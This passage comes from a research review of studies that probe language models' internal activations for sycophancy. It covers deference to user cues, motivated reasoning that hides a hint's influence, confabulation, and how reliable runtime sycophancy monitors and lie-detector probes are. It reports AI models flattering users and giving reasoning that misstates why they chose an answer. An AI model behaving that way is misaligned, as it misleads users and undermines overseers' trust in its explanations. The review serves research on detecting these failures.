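| Hindsight | solved examples that follow a hindsight-bias pattern | not testable |

Only the suggested-answer cue elicits deference to a user in the ordinary sense. With the post hoc cue, the model defers to an answer that appears to be its own, and the solved examples give it a pattern to copy but express no attitude.

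Gupta and colleagues counted an answer as flipped if the model was right without the cue but chose the cue's letter with it, and as resisted if the model was right both times. For each cue, they computed the difference-of-means direction between flipped and resisted answers on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, except for the hindsight cue, which had only one dataset. The mean AUROC ranged from 0.69 in Mistral to 0.82 in Qwen. Balancing the answer letters changed these averages by at most about 0.04, so the directions don't simply encode a preference for one letter.

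The directions also have a modest effect on the answers. The researchers subtracted them while the model answered, at a strength that kept at least 90% of the resisted answers correct. This restored the right answer in 7% (Llama) to 20% (Qwen) of the flipped cases, compared with under 5% for random directions.

### Deference or a hard question

Testing on a new dataset rules out explanations based on the topics of any one dataset, but question difficulty remains a possible explanation. A model is more likely to abandon an answer it was initially unsure of. A direction that measured uncertainty would therefore separate answers the model changed from answers it kept in every dataset, because every dataset has some questions that are hard for the model.

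Gupta and colleagues controlled for this by running the same analysis on the same questions with the cue removed. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "I've grown to believe that C is the answer", followed by a physics question. Without that sentence, the model has nothing to defer to. If a probe can still predict from the physics question alone whether the model will flip when the cue is present, the probe must be using something about the question. The AUROC with the cue minus the AUROC without it measures what the cue adds.

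They used this control on base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Most base models rarely flip, so the researchers took the labels from the corresponding assistant model and asked whether the base model's activations could predict them. These are averages over the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families:

| Cue | Assistant model, with cue | Base model, with cue | Base model, without cue |
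|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The base models register a user's suggestion but hardly distinguish the other cues from the question itself. Averaged over cues, their directions beat random ones by 0.01 to 0.09, depending on the model family, compared with 0.20 to 0.31 for the assistant models. Gupta and colleagues conclude from this that alignment training strengthens the signal three- to fivefold.

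That comparison is uneven because the published control for question difficulty covers only the base models, so the assistant models' figures of 0.69 to 0.82 still include the effect of difficulty. Running the control on the assistant models would show how much of those figures comes from deference.

The correction could be large. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how much a user's opinion changed a model's verdict on each of 240 moral questions and 240 factual claims. The model's answers without pressure explained a median of 71% of the variation in this change across the moral questions and 45% across the factual claims.

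A stricter control compares answers to the same question. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged each trivia answer in four ways: simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal and a report that everyone else disagreed. For each question where the model yielded to some challenges and resisted others, they subtracted the average activation before the replies that resisted from the average before those that yielded. This cancels out subject and difficulty, because both averages concern the same question.

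Almost no signal was left on questions not used to compute the direction. The AUROC was 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B, where the thresholds set by shuffled labels were 0.57 and 0.58. The same method perfectly detected whether the prompt contained a challenge. In an early test with 52 replies, a direction scored 0.81 on its own training data but 0.53 on new questions.

These models are much smaller than the ones Gupta and colleagues used, and only 48 and 40 questions had the mixed outcomes that the method needs, so the test could have missed a weaker signal. The result still shows that a high AUROC from a few dozen examples can be pure overfitting, so the missing control on the assistant models matters more.

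### Whether the cues share a direction

In Qwen, the directions for four of the seven cues (suggested answer, distractor fact, wrong examples and squares) have pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.85. A direction learned from one of these cues predicts flips under another with an average AUROC of 0.79. In Llama, only one of the six pairs has a cosine above 0.10 (suggested answer and distractor fact, at 0.56), and the average AUROC across cues is 0.55. Gemma and Mistral fall in between, and in OLMo the four directions are no more similar to one another than to the other three. Gupta and colleagues chose this group of cues by looking at Qwen, so the high cosines and AUROC there are partly a result of that selection.

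Some of the difference between Qwen and Llama arises because the estimates are less stable in Llama. Directions for the same cue from different datasets have an average cosine of 0.69 in Qwen and 0.47 in Llama, so even two cues with the same true direction would score well below 1. Directions for different cues have an average cosine of 0.34 in Qwen and 0.07 in Llama. Dividing these by the same-cue figures gives 0.49 for Qwen and 0.15 for Llama, so some of the difference is probably real.

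Steering makes Llama's cues look much less separate. At a higher strength than before, a cue's own direction corrected 29.2% of its flipped answers, directions from other cues corrected 21.9%, and a random direction corrected 0.8%. Three quarters of the effect carried over between directions that are almost at right angles on average. One possible reason is that the cosines cover all layers at once. Activations usually grow with depth, so the late layers affect the cosines most, while steering may work mainly through earlier layers where the directions are more alike. Comparing the cues one layer at a time would test this.

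Cues that look alike can also have different directions. A user's statement "I think it's C" and an invented earlier turn in which the assistant chose C both anchor the model to an answer, but the cosine similarity between their directions is −0.25 in Llama and at most 0.40 in the other model families.

Llama-3.1-8B seems to respond to pressure differently depending on whether the user proposes an answer. Chen and colleagues compared the ten attention heads with the strongest effect on the model's answer under several forms of pressure. Eight of the ten were the same whether the user gave the letter of a multiple-choice option, named a wrong answer to an open question, put one forward in a later turn, or described one without using its words (hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element"). When the user only asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were the same. Several of the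 heads specific to this question carried the model's original, correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it.

This makes sense, because a user who names an answer gives the model something to adopt, while a user who only expresses doubt gives it a reason to drop its own answer. A monitor trained on examples where users state opinions could therefore miss cases where the model drops its answer after repeated questioning.

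Different motives for agreeing may overlap more in a model's representations than different cues do. In *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), Gemma-2 played characters who agree out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict. Probes distinguished the three perfectly from layer 14 on, but the instructions described each character, so the probes may have detected the descriptions. The representations of the three shared a dominant direction and differed only in smaller components.

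### What alignment training adds

Gupta and colleagues trace most of this susceptibility to alignment training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. They report that four of the five base models flip only 0.2% to 4% as many answers as their assistant versions. Those are raw counts, however, and the base models also gave far fewer usable answers. Dividing the flipped answers by all flipped and resisted ones gives a fairer comparison:

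| Family | Base model | Assistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 24% |

By this measure, the first four base models flip between 0.7% and 13% as often as their assistant versions, which is still a large difference. Only Qwen's base model flips more often than its assistant. Qwen's developers used earlier assistant models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. This may have taught the base model to follow cues, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

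Across OLMo-2's training stages, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies. The flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7%, and the directions after this stage already had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those of the finished model.

Huang and Cai find more deference before alignment training. They followed 30 training histories through 741 saved versions of the models. They showed each model a short moral story, supplied a verdict as if the model had given it, and then had the user disagree or make a neutral remark. The neutral remark served as a control, because models also drop verdicts when the user hasn't disagreed. At one point in pretraining, OLMo-3 7B dropped 46% of its supplied verdicts after a neutral remark.

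In most of these histories, deference was present before alignment training. Alignment training raised or lowered it by a median of 0.11, on a scale where 1 means that disagreement always changes a verdict and a neutral remark never does. In OLMo-3 7B, deference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 late in pretraining, soon after the developers added data containing instructions. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning.

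Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Gupta and colleagues gave base models the same prompts as the assistant models, in a format that base models may not treat as a conversation, while Huang and Cai marked the turns with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. Several models in the newer study were pretrained on data that included instructions. A model's moral verdict is also easier to shift than its correct answer to a question.

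Alignment training seems to determine where a model gives way under pressure. After accounting for how each model answered without pressure, Huang and Cai found that a base model's pattern of yielding explained a median of only 3% of the remaining variation in its assistant version's pattern. For models that went through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the pattern of the version saved after that stage usually explained most of that variation.

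Chen and colleagues found something similar in attention heads. Seven of the ten heads that carry a stated opinion in the Llama-3.1-8B assistant were already among the top ten in its base model. The assistant's ten had more than twice as much effect in the assistant as in the base model, while the heads that retrieve answers were almost unchanged. These results also fit the no-cue control, in which a suggested answer was the only cue to leave a clear trace in the base models.

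In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, base models took the user's side on 71% to 72% of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral. However, the prompts began with a first-person description of the user, so a base model that continues a conservative's self-description with a conservative answer may be predicting what that person would write next. It would then be representing the user's stance without deferring to it.

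The same paper finds that preference training adds little sycophancy, while Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, find that it adds a lot. Both studied OLMo-3 7B:

| Study | User's challenge | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Blame The Preferences* | rebuttals that escalate to arguments and citations | 60.5% | 63.8% |
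| Blank and colleagues | insistence of varying force | 12% | 32% |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is the type of challenge, though the questions also differed. A model that already changes its answer in response to invented citations has less room to get worse than one that still keeps its answer when the challenge is mere insistence.

Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in the preference data (0.004%) in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the assistant wrongly gave way. In about half of the pairs, the reply labelled better came from a large, more sycophantic model and the other from a small, less sycophantic one. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. So a developer can't rule out deference by checking the training data for examples of it.

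### Which language models

If deference has one direction in Gemma-3-12B and at least two in Llama-3.1-8B, no single description of how language models represent it fits them all. An experiment on one model can show that a single direction is possible, or that not every model has one. One study tested two models and the other tested five, which is far too few to estimate how common each arrangement is.

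Llama-3.1-8B is the model in which deference on facts separates from deference on opinions, most cues separate from one another, and stated opinions separate from bare doubt. It and its close relatives are also among the most studied models. Conclusions drawn mainly from them, including any in this report, may exaggerate how fragmented deference is in other models.

The more effective of two challenges can differ between models. In Aamir and Bin Adil's experiment, Qwen switched to a wrong answer 50% of the time after "Are you sure?" and 38% of the time after an emotional appeal. Llama switched 38% of the time after "Are you sure?" and 52% of the time after the emotional appeal.

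Assistants trained from the same base model can also differ in how readily they defer to a user. Huang and Cai compared two assistants that different developers had trained from the Llama-3.1 8B base. In one of their stories, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When a user disagreed with the assistant's verdict, the chance of abandoning it rose from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own assistant. Computing the fact and opinion directions in both would help show whether the base model or its later training determines how those directions are arranged. Until then, a developer who wants to use a deference probe on a new or retrained model has to test it again on facts, opinions and each kind of pressure.

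## Reasoning and arguing toward a fixed answer

In the seven-cue experiment, the models answered with a single letter. When a model writes out its reasoning first, as most current models do, a cue can shape the whole argument. This is called motivated reasoning. For example, suppose a model answers A to a science question. When the same question includes a note that an expert favours B, the model writes several plausible paragraphs that conclude B and never mention the expert. A reader would take these paragraphs for the model's reasons, but the model would have argued for A without the note.

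The definition depends on what the model would otherwise have said, so researchers can't label a reply without a second one to compare it with. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked each question with and without a hint and sorted nearly all the replies into three groups:

| Answer without the hint | Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
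| A | B | B | motivated |
| A | B | A | resistant |
| B | B | B | aligned |

Motivated and aligned replies both end at the hinted option, so telling them apart is like telling sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. Following the hint isn't necessarily a mistake, since an expert's opinion deserves some weight, but a motivated reply misleads because it doesn't mention that opinion.

### Before and after the reasoning

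Mirtaheri and Belkin tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. For every question, they wrote a hinted prompt for each answer option, using three kinds of hint:

| Hint | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | a note that an expert indicates the answer |
| Consistency | an earlier assistant turn that gives the answer, then a request to explain the reasoning |
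| Metadata | a markup tag that names the correct choice |

Only the sycophancy hint involves deferring to another person, who is an expert rather than the user. The consistency hint changed the most answers and the metadata hint the fewest. But the consistency prompt is close to a request for justification, because the model has to explain an answer it has supposedly already given.

The researchers discarded replies to the sycophancy and metadata hints if the reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They did not filter replies to the consistency hint this way.

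Their probe, a Recursive Feature Machine, doesn't look for a single direction. It compares a new activation x with each training activation x′ and gives more weight to the labels of similar ones. Similarity falls with distance:

similarity = exp(−distance(x, x′) / L)

The constant L sets how quickly it falls. After each fit, the probe finds the directions along which its predictions change most, gives more weight to distances along them, and fits again. It does this ten times.

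A nonlinear probe can combine information that the model itself may never have combined. If an activation contains both the hinted option and the option the model would have chosen, the probe can learn to check whether they match. A linear probe could do this only if the model had already compared them, as with the author's stance toward the library. Success with a nonlinear probe is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents its own motivation. Linear probes did worse in most settings, especially before the reasoning, but they did better on Llama after it.

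Before the model wrote any reasoning, the flexible probe distinguished prompts that would lead to motivated reasoning from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. When separating only motivated from aligned cases, it did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the full reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly in Qwen and Gemma and narrowly in Llama.

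This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on many labelled examples from the same benchmark with the same kind of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only written instructions. A classifier trained on the text of those examples would be a fairer baseline.

### Recovering the hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the hinted option at the end of the reasoning. For Qwen and Gemma, accuracy was above 86% in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. It was lower for Llama. Accuracy stayed high even when the model had not followed the hint, so the probes weren't just detecting the final answer.

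For example, with Qwen on MMLU and the sycophancy hint, accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and rose to 0.95 by the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint was still available during the dip, because attention can retrieve it from the prompt at any time. Near the end, the model may attend to everything in the prompt that names an option, so the late rise doesn't show that the hint decided the answer.

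*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes a model's final answer from the candidate it is about to name. In its logic puzzles, a probe applied before the reasoning identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, against a baseline of 18.0%, which gives no sign that the answer was fixed in advance. Other tasks may differ. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks for early commitment in yes-or-no questions, using a difference-of-means direction at the last token before the reasoning.

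In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), the researchers set the model's conclusion themselves, so they know where it came from. They record a model's activations as it prepares to write a haiku about one subject, such as quarks, and remove the part that isn't specific to that subject. They then insert the rest when the user has asked for a haiku about something else. According to the title, the models defend the resulting false belief about what the user requested.

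### Motivated or merely unsure

As in the seven-cue experiment, the probe might be detecting the model's uncertainty about the question instead of any effect of the hint. Take two questions with four options each. The model would answer A to both, but it is sure of only one:

| Hinted option | Question the model is sure of | Question it is unsure of |
|---|---|---|
| A | aligned | aligned |
| B | resistant | motivated |
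| C | resistant | motivated |
| D | resistant | motivated |

Now imagine a probe that detects only uncertainty. It gives every prompt in the right-hand column the same high score and every prompt in the left-hand column the same low one. Compared with the two aligned prompts, a motivated prompt wins once and ties once:

AUROC = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.75

Compared with all five prompts that aren't motivated, it wins four times and ties once:

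AUROC = 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 0.5 = 0.90

Real questions don't divide this neatly, and no probe would measure uncertainty perfectly, but 0.90 is far enough above the measured 0.65 to 0.82 to allow for both. The differences between benchmarks also fit this explanation. Hints changed many answers on CommonsenseQA, where several options can seem reasonable, while AQuA's algebra problems had the largest share of resistant replies.

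The hints did change the model's answers. If the model had been picking a new option at random, it would have chosen one of the two unhinted options twice as often as the hinted one, but Mirtaheri and Belkin report that switches to unhinted options were uncommon. It is still unclear whether the probe detects the hint's influence or the uncertainty that made that influence possible.

Truth offers the probe another shortcut. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time without a hint. Then 75% of the aligned replies are correct. A motivated reply can be correct only if the model was wrong to begin with (25% of questions) and the hint pointed to the right one of the three remaining options. If the model follows all hints equally often, that makes about 8% of the motivated replies correct and 92% wrong. A probe that detected only wrong answers would have an AUROC of:

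(0.92 + 0.75) / 2 ≈ 0.83

The paper's controls don't address either shortcut. The training and test questions are different, so the probe can't have memorised them. The keyword filter removes open admissions, and hinting at every option in turn keeps the hinted letter from being very informative. But the paper has no probe trained on the question alone, and no equivalent of the no-cue control that Gupta and colleagues used. The existing data would allow a stricter test, because every question appears with every hint. The researchers could compare motivated and aligned prompts within the same question, much as Aamir and Bin Adil did with trivia.

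### A test with only correct answers

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, removed the truth shortcut and measured how much the question alone reveals. They took maths problems that a model had answered wrongly, added a user's suggestion of the correct answer, and kept the replies that switched to it without mentioning the suggestion. For comparison, they used problems that the model had solved without help. All the replies in both groups are therefore correct. These are the AUROCs for telling the groups apart:

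| Information available to the classifier | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations after the reasoning | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Activations for the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Text of the reasoning | 0.611 | 0.751 |

The question alone accounts for roughly half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Some of that comes from the design, because one group consists of problems the model failed and the other of problems it solved.

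The researchers then tested the same probes on wrong answers that human annotators had labelled faithful or unfaithful, depending on whether the stated reasoning had produced the answer. In Llama, the probe trained on hinted replies had an average AUROC of 0.62 across layers and the question-only probe 0.41, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the transfer. In Qwen, the maths probe did not transfer (0.48), but a probe trained on logic questions did in an exploratory test.

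Even this signal may not be a record of the model's motive. Angdembay and colleagues deleted the hint before running the question and reply back through the model to record its activations. Because a model's activations depend only on the text it receives, anything the probe picked up must have been recoverable from the question and the wording of the reply. Mirtaheri and Belkin left the hint in the prompt, which gave their probes more information but also more shortcuts.

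The labels may also be unstable. When Angdembay and colleagues retested models without a hint on problems they had supposedly failed, the models solved 59%. *Telling FIBS* (2026) avoids this by keeping only questions that a model answers with the same letter ten times out of ten. The researchers then repeat each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get one reply that follows the hint and one that doesn't. Both replies have the same question and hint, so a probe can't use either to distinguish them. But one reply contradicts the model's stable answer, so a truth probe could still separate them. The method therefore suits a study of deception but wouldn't isolate motivated reasoning.

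### Where in the reasoning the model gives way

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) tracked sycophancy sentence by sentence in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the test conversations, a user shares worries or a personal story, then asks a science question and suggests a wrong answer. The researchers used only questions that the model usually answered correctly when asked neutrally.

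After each sentence of reasoning, they measured how likely the model was to give each answer at that point, and calculated:

log (probability of the correct answer / probability of the user's answer)

In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested that the most common events at tectonic plate boundaries are tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, with a score of 5.4. It then wrote that, given what had happened to the village, it was leaning towards the user's answer, and the score fell to −2.4.

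The researchers trained two kinds of regressor to predict this score from the activations at the end of each sentence. R² is the share of the variation that a regressor explains:

| Model | R², linear | R², small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.28 | 0.48 |

A single direction captures less than half of the variation in each model. The regressors also predict which answer the model is leaning towards, but not why. The score would fall in the same way if the model reached the same error without a user's involvement, and the study has no such conversations for comparison. The researchers split their data at random and don't say whether they kept sentences from the same conversation together. If they didn't, neighbouring sentences may have made the prediction easier.

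The "anchors" of the title are sentences that lower the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points, as estimated from 20 continuations before the sentence and 20 after it. Linear probes distinguished anchors from sentences with the opposite effect with 74% to 85% accuracy. But the number of anchors is hard to reconcile with the definition, because a share can't fall by 50 points more than twice unless it recovers in between. The study reports 1,462 such falls and 360 rises of that size, and only about 140 conversations contain any anchor. That is about ten steep falls and fewer than three steep rises per conversation, in reasoning that averages about 20 sentences. The regression results are more reliable because they don't depend on these labels.

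The study also concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and isn't determined by the prompt, because probes at the end of the prompt reached only 55% to 68% accuracy. If scores follow a bell curve, Mirtaheri and Belkin's AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 corresponds to an accuracy of 61% to 74%. The ranges then overlap, so the two studies may not contradict each other as they seem to. Duszenko and colleagues had also removed the questions the model usually got wrong, which should weaken any signal from uncertainty. Both sets of results are compatible with a model that starts out more or less likely to be sycophantic and settles on an answer as it writes.

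### Scoring sycophancy during the reasoning

*MONICA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that checks for sycophancy while a model is reasoning and intervenes when it detects any. At regular intervals, a linear probe turns the activations of the latest tokens into a "sycophantic drift score" between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the system steers the model more strongly against a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy.

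Activations from complete responses hardly distinguished sycophantic reasoning from other reasoning, so the researchers had another language model pick out sentences that showed one or the other, such as the sycophantic "The user says C, so I will go with C". They trained the probes on 2,000 examples built from each kind of sentence. The probes were more than 80% accurate in the middle and later layers of Qwen3-4B on a validation set built the same way.

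Selecting sentences by their wording makes the task easier, and the paper does not compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text. This selection also biases the examples toward open deference, as in that example sentence, where the user can see why the model chose C. A probe trained on such sentences could miss motivated reasoning, in which the model follows the user but invents other reasons for its answer.

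MONICA had mixed effects on behaviour. On AIME competition maths problems where the user made a wrong suggestion, the three models averaged 44% correct answers under MONICA, compared with 29% to 37% under four other methods. But they also adopted the wrong suggestion in 14% of cases, compared with 5% to 13% under the other methods. A model can give more correct answers without deferring less if it makes fewer mistakes of its own.

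Monitoring a model's reasoning can help only if the reasoning goes wrong along with the answer. The two usually went wrong together in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text. The rates of sycophancy in reasoning and answers differed by an average of 1.4 percentage points after one message and 0.8 after several. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which the reasoning remains correct but the model gives in to the user in its final answer. Replacing that answer with the one the reasoning supported did more harm than good on both of the paper's question sets. This failure is sycophancy but not motivated reasoning, because the model never argues for the answer it gives.

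### Arguing a side because someone asked

A user can also set the conclusion openly. Someone preparing for a debate may ask for the best case for the sugar tax, and a model that opposes the tax can write it without misleading anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares such cases to acting, where the performer says false things to an audience that knows they are fictional.

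The resulting argument may be identical to one produced by motivated reasoning. In each of these cases, the model argues for the tax without mentioning the user's opinion:

| Request | Model's own answer | Case | Argument conflicts with own answer | User assigned the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the tax a good idea? I think so." | against | motivated reasoning | yes | no |
| "Is the tax a good idea? I think so." | for | genuine agreement | no | no |
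| "Write the case for the tax." | against | advocacy | yes | yes |
| "Write the case for the tax." | for | advocacy | no | yes |

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained their probe on motivated and aligned replies, the first two rows of the table. A probe trained this way could succeed by detecting the conflict, but it would then also flag the debate speech in the third row. To find motivated reasoning alone, a monitor has to detect both the conflict and the fact that nobody asked the model to argue that side.

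No one seems to have published an experiment that recorded a model's activations while it argued an assigned side of an open-ended question. The nearest evidence again comes from maths, where Angdembay and colleagues had seven models either solve a problem or justify a correct answer they had been given. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of reply in every model, even though the instruction was removed before the activations were recorded. In Llama, probes trained on requested justification transferred to cases where the model followed a hint without mentioning it, and vice versa, with an average AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63, so the two have something in common.

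However, probes for requested justification failed on reasoning that human annotators had judged, with an AUROC of 0.43 on wrong answers. Requested justifications, the easiest examples to produce, were therefore a poor substitute for the reasoning a monitor would need to catch.

Lie detectors have a similar problem. Von Klinski and colleagues tested several probes, including one trained on examples from a model told to be either honest or deceptive. In Llama 3.3 70B, that probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when true and false answers came with the same role. A probe trained on such examples can learn to detect the instruction the model was given.

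### Probes for persuasion

Work on persuasion has mostly examined its effect on the listener. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes to detect whether the listener was persuaded, the listener's personality, and whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. They used about 100 synthetic dialogues per category and read the activations of Llama-3.2-3B as it processed conversations written by other models or people.

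In dialogues between AI agents, the probe for success had a perfect AUROC at the second-last turn, near the point where the listener usually decides. In conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, it did best around turns 8 to 12 of about 20, when people tended to say whether they would give. In one conversation where the listener had refused, the probe misclassified friendliness as agreement, and its estimated chance of success rose at the end when the speakers exchanged pleasantries such as "Have a nice day!"

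The attitude measured here is the listener's, and the activations come from a model that took no part in the conversation. The probe for the type of appeal does concern the speaker, but people can use logic or emotion on either side of a question, whether or not they believe what they are saying. These probes could help find persuasive passages in large collections of dialogues, but they were not built to distinguish a model's own conviction from a position it was assigned.

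Steering results are not specific to persuasion either. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), a direction built from persuasion data had much the same effect as directions for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating characters. Being persuaded may involve different mechanisms from persuading others. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) attributes being persuaded to a few attention heads whose attention the persuasive text redirects.

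Models' own leanings seem to affect how they argue even when someone else chooses the side. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a model talked with people about feminism, arguing either that it had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough. The first position seemed to fit the model's tendencies less well, and when arguing for it, the model relied less on evidence and more often hedged, asked questions and changed the subject. Participants found the model no less persuasive on that side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), by contrast, reports that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe.

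If this difference comes from a conflict between the assigned side and the model's own view, the model's activations may reflect the conflict too. Hedging alone would not reliably indicate this conflict, because a model may also hedge when it has little evidence for a view it holds.

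## Probes that watch for sycophancy in use

A monitor for sycophancy would run while a model talks to real users. It would score each reply and alert someone when the score passes a threshold. Probes suit this job because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, so they add very little cost. What the probe should respond to is harder to settle:

| Conversation | Should the monitor alert? | Probe for agreement | Probe for false claims by the user |
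|---|---|---|---|
| The user says 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees although it can subtract | yes | alert | alert |
| The user says 18 − 12 is 6, and the model agrees | no | alert | no alert |
| The user says 18 − 12 is 5, and the model corrects this | no | no alert | alert |
| The user prefers tea, and the model agrees although it would otherwise have chosen coffee | yes | alert | no alert |
| The user prefers tea, and the model agrees and would have chosen tea anyway | no | alert | no alert |

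An alert that required both agreement and a false claim would handle the three arithmetic rows correctly. It would miss the deferential reply to the tea drinker. Reading the words alone could not catch that reply, because the last two conversations may be worded identically and differ only in what the model would have said to someone else. Recent probes come fairly close to handling the arithmetic rows correctly, but there is much less evidence on the other two.

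### A million dialogues with matching replies

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built 1.43 million short dialogues in which a user makes a factual claim and the assistant agrees. In one pair, a history teacher says that Wilhelmina Beatrice Rahner was married to Harry Houdini (true) in one dialogue and to Edward Fortunatus (false) in the other. The assistant replies "You're right" both times. The probe has to pick out the dialogue with the false claim.

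In each dialogue, the user applies pressure in one of ten formats, such as a hedged guess, a leading question, a claim of expertise or an emotional appeal. Both dialogues in a pair use the same format, so the subject, the pressure and the reply all match, and none of them reveals the label. The training and test sets also use different kinds of fact, so a probe trained on birthplaces, for example, must generalize to another kind.

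Wu and Wei trained probes for six tasks, including sycophancy, on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels. One type of probe reads a single layer at the last token, while the other reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores and takes the highest one. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

With many labels, the error falls as a power of the model's size. For the all-layer probe on sycophancy in the Qwen2.5 family, the fit is:

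E(N) = 0.115 × N^(−0.411)

N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size cuts the error by 25%, and halving the error takes a model about 5.4 times as large. With fewer labels, D, the error lies somewhere between guessing and this floor:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 1,326 / (1,326 + D√N)

The number of labels needed to cover half the distance from guessing to the floor is therefore 1,326/√N. That is about 1,900 for the smallest model and 160 for the largest. The next table gives the floor from the first formula and the labels that each model needed in practice:

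| Qwen2.5 model | Fitted error with a million labels | Labels for an error of 0.20 | Labels for 0.10 | Labels for 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.15 | 5,200 | not reached | not reached |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 1,700 | 130,000 | not reached |
| 3B | 0.07 | 810 | 2,800 | not reached |
| 7B | 0.05 | 870 | 3,000 | not reached |
| 14B | 0.04 | 710 | 2,100 | 20,000 |
| 32B | 0.03 | 520 | 1,100 | 2,700 |
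| 72B | 0.02 | 280 | 780 | 2,200 |

All seven models lie within 0.011 of the fitted floor. The formula for fewer labels is less accurate, typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.09. The sycophancy constants apply only to Qwen2.5, but the error fell as models got larger in all five families and for both types of probe.

This is encouraging for developers because a few thousand labels are enough if the model is large, though even a million won't make up for a small model.

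### Falsehood without deference

What the probes learned is less clear, because the assistant agrees in every dialogue. In the additive model of agreement and truth from the arithmetic experiments, agreeing with a false claim gives a − t and agreeing with a true one gives a + t. The difference between them is:

(a − t) − (a + t) = −2t

Agreement is present on both sides of the comparison, so a probe can succeed by detecting only that the claim is false, without learning anything about deference. Wu and Wei describe the property as agreement with a false claim, which is accurate for their data, but a probe could score just as well without detecting the agreement.

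The all-layer probe takes its highest score from anywhere in the dialogue after the first few tokens, including the user's message, so a false claim by the user could trigger it before the assistant replies. If it works this way, it would also flag an assistant that corrects the user. Wu and Wei include no corrections in this dataset. Running the trained probes on the same dialogues with the reply changed to "No, that's wrong" would show whether this happens, with little extra work.

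Their results do rule out one simpler shortcut. A probe might detect only that a name doesn't fit, as Edward Fortunatus doesn't fit Wilhelmina Rahner. In one of the ten formats, however, the user says that the answer is *not* a given name, so the claim is false when the name fits. A probe for poor fit would be right on nine formats and exactly wrong on the tenth. Its AUROC over the whole set would be:

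0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.90

That is an error of 0.10. The probes on models with 3 billion parameters or more did better, so they must have used something closer to the truth of the whole claim.

The comparison with Wu and Wei's plain truth task suggests the same conclusion. That task uses statements from the same source, but without a user or an assistant. At 72 billion parameters, its fitted error is 0.06, three times the error for sycophancy. We would expect sycophancy to be harder to detect if the probe had to find deference as well as falsehood. It was probably easier because Wu and Wei had filtered the facts.

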